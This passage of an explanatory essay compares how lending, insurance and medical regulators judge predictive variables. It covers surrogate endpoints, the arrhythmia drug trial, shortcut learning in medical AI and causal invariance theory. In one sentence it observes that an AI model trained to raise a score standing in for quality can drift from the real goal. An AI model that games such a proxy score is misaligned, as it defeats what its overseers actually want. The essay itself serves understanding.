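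For a machine-learned credit score with hundreds of inputs, this is a realistic description of what a bank can do. No published research exists on most of those inputs, and a strict reading of the 2011 text would have favoured familiar variables over better ones. But the two substitutes test different things from the requirement they replace. An interpretability measure can show that phone brand strongly affects the score, but not why owners of a particular brand repay. Benchmarking compares the model with another one, and if both learned from loans made before the cheap phone came out, they will agree and both be wrong. The 2011 guidance itself warned banks against taking false comfort from a close match with a benchmark.

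The new document also has less force, since it sets no enforceable standards and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

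The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as too new and fast-changing, but covers other kinds of AI. It therefore applies to a machine-learned model that predicts loan default, but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Later that year the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating what it calls "Super Intelligence" in banks' normal business, including credit decisions. The framework's headings include permitted uses, human control, testing, documentation and an extension of model risk management.

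In the other change of 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, on the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. The 1997 test set out how banks could justify a variable with a disparate impact, so it would have had no purpose under the amended regulation. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral variable as a stand-in for race. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. Lenders must still tell applicants the reasons for a refusal, so federal credit law firmly requires them to name variables but does very little to make them justify those variables.

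### Six kinds of nexus

Before these changes, officials and lawyers had been working toward a looser standard for alternative data, the industry's term for information outside a traditional credit report. They said such data should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Kesari and Verstraete collected their statements and found that almost everyone used a different adjective to describe that nexus.

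| Who asked for it | Kind of nexus | What Kesari and Verstraete think it is about |
|---|---|---|
| OCC fair-lending handbook (2023) | Concrete | Simplicity |
| Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision (2023) | Sufficient | Disparate impact |
| Another Federal Reserve official (2017) | Obvious | Intuition |
| A Federal Trade Commission official, in a CFPB report (2019) | Logical | Inferences from membership of a group |
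| Bank Policy Institute, a group representing banks (2021) | Close | Disparate impact |
| Goodwin Procter, a law firm (2024) | Significant | Consistency |

None of these remarks was a formal rule. The OCC handbook, for example, said only that a scoring system might carry less fair-lending risk if it used few attributes, simple decision rules or data with a concrete nexus. But Kesari and Verstraete think financial technology companies were treating the remarks as hints about how to build their products.

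They also expect trouble if the phrases reach a court, because American judges tend to treat each adjective as a separate test. In *Pacific Operators Offshore v. Valladolid* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether a federal compensation scheme for offshore oil operations covered a worker killed at a facility on land. The majority asked whether the injury had a "substantial nexus" to the operations at sea. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the phrase came from tax cases, where it did not require a causal relationship, and preferred the established test of proximate cause. Under that test, a court can at least ask, for example, whether the injury was within the scope of the risk that the operations created.

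The officials agreed more about examples than about principles. They liked cash-flow data, such as the money moving through an applicant's bank account, and distrusted data on education and social media. Even this distinction is hard to maintain, because the CFPB put occupation among the data less related to a person's finances, though occupation largely determines income.

### Stories before and after the correlation

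Kesari and Verstraete trace the demand for a nexus to the "causal turn" in American lending. Shopkeepers once gave credit to people they knew, and credit bureaus later kept files of interviews and gossip. From the 1970s, lawmakers came to prefer records of the borrower's own conduct, which they saw as fairer and more closely tied to repayment. The FICO score, which dates from the late 1980s, is the result. People accepted a rationale for each of its components before anyone tested it on data: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), credit mix (10%), and new applications (10%).

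With a mined feature, the lender or insurer finds the correlation before it has an explanation. J. P. Martin, a Canadian credit-card executive, found that customers who bought cheap generic motor oil were more likely to miss payments than buyers of expensive oil. Customers who bought carbon monoxide monitors, or pads to stop furniture from scratching the floor, almost always paid. Kesari and Verstraete point out that two explanations for the oil correlation fit the same data: careful people may look after both their engines and their debts, or rich families may drive cars that need expensive oil and pass the habit on to their children.

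Which story is right affects the variable's reliability. If the second is right, the variable will weaken when expensive cars become common among people with ordinary incomes, as the phone did in the loan example, but if the first is right, it may not. Either story would satisfy a rule that requires only an understandable relationship, but a lender that picked the wrong one would watch for the wrong change.

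Traditionally, a variable was judged by whether its predictive value could be explained in advance. Kesari and Verstraete would also allow explanations found after the discovery, partly because applicants have a harder time manipulating a variable that nobody would have guessed. In their example, shoppers who buy a Christmas wreath but no lights turn out to be better customers for a store credit card. Nobody would have predicted this, but a retailer might later find that income explains both purchases.

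However, they think testing, rather than the story, should establish whether a variable predicts repayment. They want regulators to judge models by performance, using audits, tests on altered data and methods of causal inference, and they want measures of creditworthiness to be validated repeatedly. They suggest extending laws that already require lenders to report data, such as the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, to cover alternative data.

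Stories about why a variable is predictive still let the public decide whether the reason is acceptable, as they did in the dispute over medical debt. For example, marital status might predict repayment because unmarried borrowers have fewer relatives to help them out. Kesari and Verstraete think people could reasonably disagree about whether to distribute credit on that basis, but can debate this only if they know the basis.

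The division is sensible but less clear-cut than it looks. If the public will accept or reject a variable because of its causal story, that story has to be true, and predictive tests cannot establish that. A lender could show for ten years that oil purchases predict default and still not know whether it was rewarding carefulness or inherited wealth, which most people would judge very differently. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the causal inference methods on their list of tools. Their article is a legal argument and offers no data on whether variables chosen by testing alone last as long as those chosen with a theory.

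### Actuaries and causation

Insurers had this argument decades before lenders did, and more openly. They file their rating plans with state regulators, and state laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under these laws, a price difference is usually fair if it reflects a difference in expected cost.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* (1980) says the law should not require causality, because insurers often cannot prove a cause-and-effect relationship statistically. It also says that a characteristic should be neither obscure nor irrelevant to the protection the insurer sells. For example, living in a river valley does not by itself cause a flood claim, but it bears a reasonable relationship to the hazard.

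The example shows how narrowly actuaries were using the word "cause". Moving a house from a hilltop to the valley floor would raise its chance of flooding, so location is a causal feature in the ordinary statistical sense. The industry resisted causality partly because it did not want to have to prove that one factor produces a loss on its own, which few scientists would demand.

The Actuarial Standards Board sets professional standards for American actuaries. The 2005 version of its standard *Risk Classification* told them to select characteristics related to expected outcomes. An actuary could demonstrate the relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated experience correlated with the characteristic, and could draw on statistics, clinical experience or expert opinion. Under the heading "Causality", the standard said that the actuary need not establish cause and effect. This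 is a level 1 standard, and it was weaker than Regulation B's in one respect, because it accepted expert opinion in place of data.

### A rational explanation

State regulators became less comfortable with this as insurers replaced simple rating tables with predictive models. In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate, adopted the white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It focuses on generalized linear models, a common type, in car and home insurance. Such a model multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. With a base price of $800, a factor of 1.2 for the district and a factor of 1.5 for a poor credit history, the premium would be 800 × 1.2 × 1.5 = $1,440.

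One item on the NAIC's checklist has the regulator ask for a rational explanation of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the expected loss. For credit history, the insurer would have to explain why people with poor credit should cost 50% more to insure. The NAIC defined a rational explanation as a plausible narrative connecting the variable with real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses, in terms an educated layperson can follow. The explanation should go beyond showing a correlation, but the NAIC did not expect proof of causation, which it considered impractical. If an insurer has no explanation, the regulator may examine the variable more closely.

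The NAIC's request is nearly the same as the OCC's 1997 test, except that it applies to every variable, whether or not it has a disparate impact, and the insurer has to make the case to a regulator who is reviewing its prices. The white paper is advice to regulators and does not change any state's law.

Insurers' trade associations objected to the request while the NAIC was drafting the paper. They argued that rating laws and the actuarial standard require an insurer to show only that a variable is related to expected cost, and that asking for an explanation as well introduces a causality requirement under another name. The request does go beyond the actuarial standard. The stronger complaint, that regulators were demanding the impossible, is harder to defend, because the NAIC explicitly said it was not asking for proof and requested a one-paragraph explanation.

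A better objection is that the NAIC's definition requires only a plausible explanation, which may not serve both of the purposes the NAIC gave. The first is to help a regulator answer a consumer, legislator or journalist who challenges an approved price, and any convincing explanation will do that. The second is to increase the regulator's confidence that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or limited to the insurer's own data, and for that the explanation must be true.

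### Credit scores in car insurance

The longest dispute of this kind concerns credit-based insurance scores, which use a person's credit history to predict how much they will cost a car or home insurer. Their use spread in the 1990s. In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the Federal Trade Commission found that the scores effectively predicted car insurance claims. It considered several explanations for the link and concluded there was not enough evidence to say which, if any, was correct.

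One explanation is that people who are careful with money are also careful on the road. Another is that people short of cash claim for small dents that others would pay for themselves. Payout data alone cannot easily distinguish the two, because both raise the insurer's costs. The second effect would weaken if the insurer raised the deductible, since small claims would then disappear. If the second explanation is right, some good drivers also pay more because they are poor.

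*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, examines how American policymakers debated the scores. Insurers defended the scores by arguing that it is fair to charge people according to predicted cost. Many policymakers also wanted to know why the scores predicted losses, and Kiviat found that they used the answer to judge whether people with low scores deserved to pay more. They considered a higher price fair if the low score came from reckless spending, but not if it came from illness or divorce.

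The rules that many states adopted follow this reasoning. A model law written by state legislators requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions, on request, for customers whose credit was damaged by events such as serious illness, the death of a spouse, divorce, identity theft or involuntary job loss. Nobody had shown that these customers were cheaper to insure than others with the same score, and the exceptions may make prices less accurate. Kiviat's evidence suggests that these policymakers used the causal account mainly to assign responsibility, so better proof of predictive accuracy would not have satisfied them.

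Reliability became the issue in Washington State in 2021. During the pandemic, federal law required lenders who gave borrowers certain kinds of relief to keep reporting their accounts as current. The state's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, argued that this had made credit histories an unreliable guide to risk, and he temporarily banned insurers from using them. His argument relied on knowing how the scores are produced, since missed payments cannot help distinguish between customers if lenders don't report them. Industry groups sued. In August 2022 a state judge overturned a later version of the ban, ruling that Kreidler had exceeded his authority. The ruling did not settle whether the scores had become worse at predicting claims.

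## What does medicine ask for beyond accuracy?

Insurance regulators have asked for a plausible explanation for each variable. Medical regulators have more often asked developers to provide research or clinical data supporting the link between a predictor's output and an illness, and then to test the software on patients. They seldom ask why an individual input predicts anything. But doctors have learned from experience that a measurement can predict an outcome well and still mislead them about what to do.

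### The three-part evaluation

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, agreed on a way to evaluate software with a medical purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the text that December. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) gives the example of software that combines gait and blood pressure with unusual inputs, such as mood or pollen count, to detect that a patient's health is starting to decline. The developer of such an app would have to show three things:

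- **Valid clinical association:** the app's output corresponds to the condition it is meant to detect, and the link is clinically accepted or well founded.
- **Analytical validation:** the software processes its inputs correctly and produces accurate, repeatable output.
- **Clinical validation:** using the output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients.

The developer can show a valid clinical association by citing existing literature, original clinical research or a professional society's guidelines, or by producing new evidence from a clinical trial or an analysis of data that someone else collected. The IMDRF called an association "well-established" if sources such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies document it, and "novel" if it involves new inputs, algorithms, patients or uses. A developer that cannot find evidence may change the software, narrow its intended use or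 keep analysing data.

This demand is weaker than it first appears. The required association is between the condition and the app's output, so the developer could show that high scores precede a decline without explaining what pollen contributes. An analysis of existing data counts as evidence, so a correlation may be enough. But the developer must still look for support outside its own test set, which a level 1 rule (accuracy only) would not require.

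Clinical validation may be more demanding, because the IMDRF defined a clinically meaningful output as one with a positive impact on health. But most of the measures it suggested describe accuracy, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software flags). An app could flag nearly every patient who is about to decline without improving anyone's health if doctors can't act on the warning.

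The FDA withdrew its version on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) linked the withdrawal to a wider relaxation of digital health regulation. The withdrawal probably had little direct effect, because the FDA had said in 2017 that the text did not change what it expected from developers. Regulators elsewhere still use the idea. The European Commission's guidance on medical software has the same three parts, and an IMDRF draft on laboratory tests (2026) has evaluators ask whether the measured substance's scientific validity is established.

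### What the FDA asks about inputs

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains that such software should use patient information whose relevance to care is supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and textbooks. It also recommends that developers tell doctors in plain language why each input is relevant.

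One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this software. If the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, the software becomes a device that the FDA will oversee, however well the variants predict on held-out data. Using the variants remains legal. This is roughly a level 2 rule (plausible link), but stricter, because the medical community has to accept the link.

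The developer would also lose the exemption if the software predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry cannot review the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that does count as a device. It recommends that developers describe their model's features and how they selected them, in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. The agency warns that models may rely on correlations "that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". To address this, it mostly recommends better testing, and it does not ask developers to supply a mechanism.

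The FDA's draft guidance gives the example of a skin cancer model whose training photographs show a ruler beside the melanomas. The model may learn to look for the ruler. Researchers have found similar shortcuts in models that recognise a particular hospital's X-rays. If the test photographs contain rulers too, the model will appear to work. The FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends checking performance separately in subgroups of patients. These checks won't reveal the shortcut if doctors at all three sites put rulers beside suspicious moles. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the FDA had made finalising the draft a priority for the coming fiscal year.

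The FDA is focusing even less on inputs as it considers how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use the technology (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA as considering a competency-based approach, modelled on how doctors are trained, licensed and periodically re-evaluated. Developers would run benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for instance on real patient records or in a prospective study. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The approach would treat a language model much like a medical student, who isn't expected to explain how every cue behind a diagnosis is causally related to the disease.

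### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

Drug regulators face a related problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of people and several years, whereas one that measures blood pressure can finish in months. Unlike a feature in a forecast, a surrogate works only if a treatment that changes it also changes the patient's outcome accordingly.

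In the 1980s, doctors had a strong case for treating extra heartbeats. People who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and sudden death usually involves a fatal disturbance in heart rhythm. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that could suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested that expectation. The investigators enrolled heart-attack survivors who averaged at least six extra beats an hour. They first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had not reduced enough.

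The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on a drug, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

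### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice had just worked out what a surrogate would need to do. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of no effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect S, and S must predict T. The demanding condition is

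P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the forecast of the outcome. The surrogate then screens off the treatment from the outcome, as the bad food screened off one actor's illness from the other's in Reichenbach's example.

A good predictor can fail this condition, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients with many extra heartbeats die, compared with 4% of those with few, and that a drug moves 80% of the first group into the second. If the extra beats captured everything the drug does, deaths in the treated group would fall from 10% to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. But if the drug also adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk by disturbing the heart in another way, deaths rise to 11.2%. Among patients with few extra beats, 10% of those on the drug then die, compared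 with 4% of those off it, so treatment still predicts death after the surrogate is known.

Prentice's criterion is hard to apply. Checking it requires a trial that measured the true outcome, and a researcher who has such a trial no longer needs the surrogate for that drug. A surrogate that passes for one drug may still fail for the next, because the next drug may have a different side effect. The check also compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. People who have few extra beats without a drug may have had healthier hearts to begin with than people who have few while taking it.

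Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, listed four ways in which a surrogate can fail.

| What goes wrong | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome | A protein that a tumour releases into the blood: removing the protein would not shrink the tumour | Sees a benefit where none exists |
| The disease has several paths to the outcome, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | A drug that lowers cholesterol in a smoker whose blood also clots too easily | Overstates the benefit |
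| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Interferon gamma for an inherited immune disorder | Misses a real benefit |
| The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process | Encainide and flecainide | Misses a harm |

Researchers had expected interferon to help white blood cells produce the chemicals that kill bacteria. In a trial of 128 patients, the drug reduced serious infections by about 70% but barely changed production of those chemicals. If the investigators had measured only this production, as a surrogate for infections, they would probably have abandoned a useful drug.

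A causal diagram of the disease would help with the tumour protein, which is an effect of the disease, and perhaps with the cholesterol. It would not have saved the patients in the arrhythmia trial, because nobody studying the disease alone would have drawn an arrow from the drug to death. The same omission can occur when developers train an AI model to raise a score that stands in for quality.

### "Reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit"

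Regulators still accept surrogates. The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate with strong evidence behind it, such as blood pressure for the risk of stroke. For serious illnesses, it has also accepted surrogates with weaker evidence since 1992, when the AIDS epidemic had made waiting for survival data hard to defend. Under this route, called accelerated approval, a company must show in well-controlled trials that its drug changes a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company can support that judgment with evidence from epidemiology, other treatments, the biology of the disease or other sources. It must usually then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

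The standard therefore accepts a causal argument provisionally and sets a deadline for testing it. Because the standard counts biology as evidence, it is closer to level 4 (stated causal position) than most rules in lending or insurance are.

In 2008 the FDA gave the cancer drug bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Later trials found much shorter delays and no improvement in survival, and the drug had serious side effects. The FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in November 2011, after patients had used the drug for nearly four years. Companies sometimes took even longer to finish their confirmatory trials, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before approval.

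### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma example that Wang and colleagues use against predictive optimisation comes from the 1990s, when American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home (Caruana and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler and more readable method. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

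Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that asthma patients in the data died less often because they usually received intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned this pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew to look for.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with the intensive care they normally get, but 20% would die at home. Of the other patients, 11% die with ordinary hospital care and 12% would die at home. A hospital forecasting next month's deaths should use 5% and 11%, and including asthma as a feature improves that forecast. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs 20% and 12%, the death rates under a treatment that these patients did not receive. The predictor ranks the two groups in the wrong order for that decision, because it rates asthma patients as lower risk when they are more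 likely to die at home.

Testing the predictor in new hospitals would not reveal the problem if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The forecast would be accurate in all of them until somebody acted on it. By contrast, testing the melanoma predictor on photographs without rulers would expose its reliance on the ruler.

Deleting the feature would not fully fix the problem either. The model would then assign asthma patients a roughly average risk, about 11%, which is still far below their risk at home. It might also recover part of the pattern from other inputs, such as an inhaler prescription. Caruana and colleagues proposed models that let doctors see and edit each feature's contribution. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, their readable model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read.

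Requiring a plausible link might not have caught the error, because someone could have argued, perhaps correctly, that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and come to hospital sooner. A causal diagram that included the hospital's decisions would have done better. Still, the researchers noticed the model's asthma rule because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A similar error about an obscure blood marker might not have contradicted anything doctors knew.

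### Taking race out of the kidney equation

In another case, doctors removed a feature that did improve predictions on average. Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so doctors use the level that remains to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. That level also depends on how much muscle a person has, which age and sex partly indicate. An equation from 2009 used age and sex, and also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured filtration at the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but there was little evidence for this.

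The multiplier affected treatment. American patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their filtration rate falls to 20. If the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. The Black patient would have to get sicker before starting to accumulate waiting time.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that estimates kidney function without using race. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, had refitted the equation and compared its estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people.

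| Equation | Patients | Typical error | Estimates within 30% of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | Black | 3.7 too high | 85.1% |
| 2009, with race | Others | 0.5 too high | 89.5% |
| 2021, without race | Black | 3.6 too low | 87.2% |
| 2021, without race | Others | 3.9 too high | 86.5% |

With the new equation, the typical error for Black patients changed direction but stayed about the same size, and estimates for everyone else became somewhat less accurate. Deleting the multiplier from the old equation would have been worse for Black patients, with estimates typically 7.1 too low, so race had been statistically informative.

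The task force acted mainly for reasons other than accuracy. It argued that race is a social category rather than a biological one, and that a single multiplier does not account for the diversity of the people it is applied to. It also wanted an equation that would not disproportionately affect one group. These reasons mostly concern fairness, but the point about biology also concerns the quality of the rationale, because nobody had established what race was standing in for.

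Asking that question led to a better predictor. The task force encouraged wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and left smaller differences between the groups. The creatinine equation still used age and sex, so the task force was not applying a general rule against stand-ins.

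### London's objection

The philosopher Alex John London thinks demanding explanations of medical AI holds it to a standard that medicine does not meet. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades and still do not fully know why it helps. Other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a particular task, and restrict it to that task.

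The arrhythmia trial strongly supports London's view. Most cardiologists accepted the rationale for the drugs, and it took a randomised comparison to show that they were killing people. London's restriction would also rule out using the pneumonia model to choose whom to send home, because the model had been shown only to forecast deaths under usual care.

Doctors did not know how aspirin and lithium worked, but they had more than accuracy to rely on. Trials had shown that giving the drugs changes the outcome, which is level 5 (evidence from intervention). Testing a predictor's accuracy on stored records gives no such evidence. The equivalent would be a trial that randomly assigns some doctors or hospitals to use the software and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Taken literally, London's argument replaces the demand for an explanation with a demand for such a trial,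 which many developers would find more expensive.

A drug may also stay reliable for longer than a predictor. Aspirin acts on bodies, which change slowly, while a predictor may depend on a hospital's scanners, billing codes and admission habits, which can change in a week. London could answer that hospitals should keep testing their predictors. That works well when outcomes appear quickly, but less well for a cancer prediction that takes five years to check.

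Knowing how a drug works also helps doctors judge treatments that a trial did not cover. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. Propafenone acts in much the same way, so cardiologists became wary of giving it to similar patients, although the trial had not included it. With only the mortality figures, they would have had no particular reason to suspect propafenone more than any other untested drug.

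Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot give patients the information they need to take part in decisions about their own care. A psychiatrist cannot fully explain how lithium works either, but can tell a patient what happened to people who took it and to people who did not. If a predictor has only passed an accuracy test, the doctor can say how often it is right, but not what is likely to happen if the patient follows its advice.

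## Why might causal features hold up better when conditions change?

In theory, if a cause produces the outcome by the same mechanism in two places, a predictor that relies on that cause should work in both, however much else differs. Statisticians have proved this under conditions that often fail in practice.

### The invariance argument

In the loan example, the cheap phone changed the link between income and phone brand but not the link between income and default. If income were the only cause of default, a lender that predicted default from income alone would still see the same default rate at each income level.

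More generally, suppose some process produces the target, Y, from its direct causes and from chance events unrelated to them. If two domains, such as two countries or two years, share that process, then P(Y | causes), the probability of each outcome given the causes, is the same in both. This property, called invariance, holds even if the causes are much more common in one domain than in the other. It requires that the domain not affect the target directly or change the process, and that the predictor include all the direct causes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

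When a feature is an effect of the outcome, the probability of the outcome given that feature can change between settings. Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a fever, compared with 10% of other people. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of feverish patients have it. In a clinic where 1% have it, only 7% of feverish patients do, although the disease causes fever in the same way.

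*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) reverses the argument by using invariance to find causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several domains and tests every possible set of features. A set passes if its relation to the target does not differ detectably between domains. The method keeps only the features that appear in every passing set. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature it keeps is a direct cause of the target.

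The method can still miss most of the causes. Bühlmann describes a test that measured 6,170 genes in ordinary yeast and in strains that each had one gene deleted. The method found only eight causal links. Six were correct, in that deleting the first gene strongly affected the second.

### The worst-case guarantee

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that a predictor based on an invariant set of features, such as the direct causes, has the smallest worst-case error. The worst case is the domain an opponent would choose after seeing the predictor, if the opponent could change anything except P(Y | causes). The opponent could choose a domain where every other feature is pure noise, and no predictor can do better there than one that uses only the causes. In the linear models they studied, the causal predictor is equally accurate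 in every domain the opponent can choose, so no other predictor can have a smaller maximum error.

This guarantee does not establish how likely the worst case is, and it assumes that the invariance extends to the new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that developers can test for invariance only across the domains they have data from. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers with only a few training domains cannot verify the conditions that would guarantee success in a new one.

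### A worked example

Suppose a factory clinic wants to predict workers' lung damage, Y, from two features. X1 is the worker's exposure to dust, which causes the damage, and X2 is the score on a breathing test, which the damage affects. X1 follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and

Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + u

Here e and u are chance influences with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to each other and to X1.

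The causal predictor uses X1 as its estimate of Y. Its error is e, so its mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is 1. The full predictor also uses the breathing test, X2. Exposure differs from the true damage by e, and the test differs from it by u. Because e and u are equally large on average, the best estimate is the midpoint, (X1 + X2)/2. This equals X1 + (e + u)/2, so its error is (e − u)/2 and its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. In ordinary conditions, leaving out the breathing test doubles the mean squared error.

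Now suppose conditions change and the clinic keeps using the same two formulas.

| What changes | Causal predictor misses by | Mean squared error | Full predictor misses by | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | e | 1 | (e − u)/2 | 0.5 |
| The air gets dustier, raising every X1 | e | 1 | (e − u)/2 | 0.5 |
| A new machine adds t to every score: X2 = Y + u + t | e | 1 | (e − u − t)/2 | 0.5 + t²/4 |
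| A broken machine gives random scores with the usual variance of 3 | e | 1 | X1/2 + e − X2/2 | 2 |
| A new machine reverses the scale: X2 = −Y + u | e | 1 | X1 + 1.5e − 0.5u | 3.5 |
| Masks halve the harm from dust: Y = 0.5·X1 + e | e − X1/2 | 1.25 | (e − u)/2 − X1/4 | 0.5625 |

Each error comes from substituting the new equations into the old formula. With the reversed scale, X2 = −X1 − e + u, so the full predictor gives (u − e)/2. Subtracting that from Y = X1 + e leaves X1 + 1.5e − 0.5u. Because the terms are independent, their squared coefficients add up to 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. With masks, X2 = 0.5·X1 + e + u, so the full predictor gives 0.75·X1 + (e + u)/2. Its error is (e − u)/2 − X1/4, and the squared coefficients add up to 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625.

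A distribution shift does not necessarily favour the causal predictor. Dustier air changes neither predictor's error. A machine that adds t to the scores makes the full predictor worse than the causal one only if t²/4 exceeds 0.5, so |t| must exceed √2, or about 1.41. That is about 80% of the scores' standard deviation, so the machine would have to be badly miscalibrated, though someone gaming a score might push a feature that far.

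When masks weaken the mechanism by which dust causes damage, both predictors get worse, but the full predictor's error is still less than half the causal predictor's. The full predictor uses the breathing test, which reflects the damage that actually occurred, while the causal predictor still weights dust as if nobody wore a mask. The clinic's choice of predictor should therefore depend on which link changes and by how much.

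Which predictor does better also depends on how likely each change is. If the only possible change is the reversed scale, with probability p, the full predictor's expected error is 0.5(1 − p) + 3.5p = 0.5 + 3p. The causal predictor has a lower expected error only if p is greater than one in six. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a related result for a feature that is an effect of the target, where the link between the two varies randomly between domains. If the link is zero on average, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as one fitted to all the features. Otherwise, that is guaranteed only if the link varies enough.

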